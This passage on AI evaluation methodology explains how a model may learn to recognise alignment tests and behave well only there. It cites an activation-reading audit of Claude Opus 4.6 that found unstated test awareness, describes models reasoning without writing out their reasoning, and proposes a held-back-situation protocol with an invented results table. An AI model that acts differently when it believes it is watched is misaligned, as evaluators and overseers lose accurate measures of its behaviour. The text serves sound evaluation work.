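If training reduces the observed rate of misbehaviour from 10% to 2%, the model may have improved. Or its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't recognise a test (*m*) may still be 10%, but it may now recognise 80% of the test cases and behave well in those. Training on cases like the test could have either effect. OpenAI warns that its documents about AI behaviour might likewise make models better at noticing tests rather than better behaved.

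*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

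More realistic tests help, and so does comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary use. Neither gives an exact value for *q*.

### Holding back whole kinds of situation

Developers can now raise scores on alignment benchmarks with little human effort. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models by itself and improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten kinds of failure it worked on. Developers need to check whether such gains carry over to situations the training did not target.

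1. Sort the test cases into kinds of situation, according to what the temptation is, who faces it and whether the model can act or only talk.
2. Hold back whole kinds before training starts. If the training data includes blackmail, a new blackmail story with different names is not a held-back case.
3. Test the model before training, and train a control copy on the same amount of harmless material.
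4. Ask some held-back questions both with and without cues from the training data, such as its format or subject.
5. Look for signs that the model recognises the tests, and check whether they become more common after training.
6. Report the results on trained-like and held-back situations separately.
7. Keep one held-back set for the very end. A developer who picks the best of many training methods by their held-back scores has started to train for those scores.

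Suppose a developer has 20 kinds of situation with 50 cases each, and holds back ten kinds. These results are invented.

| Situations | Misbehaviour before training | Misbehaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training cases | 20% | 2% |
| Held back | 20% | 18% |
| All together | 20% | 10% |

Training nearly removed the problem in familiar situations and may have changed nothing in the others, but the combined figure makes it look as if training halved the problem everywhere. The margin of error for the held-back row should be calculated from its ten kinds of situation rather than its 500 cases, because a model that fails on one blackmail story will probably fail on the next.
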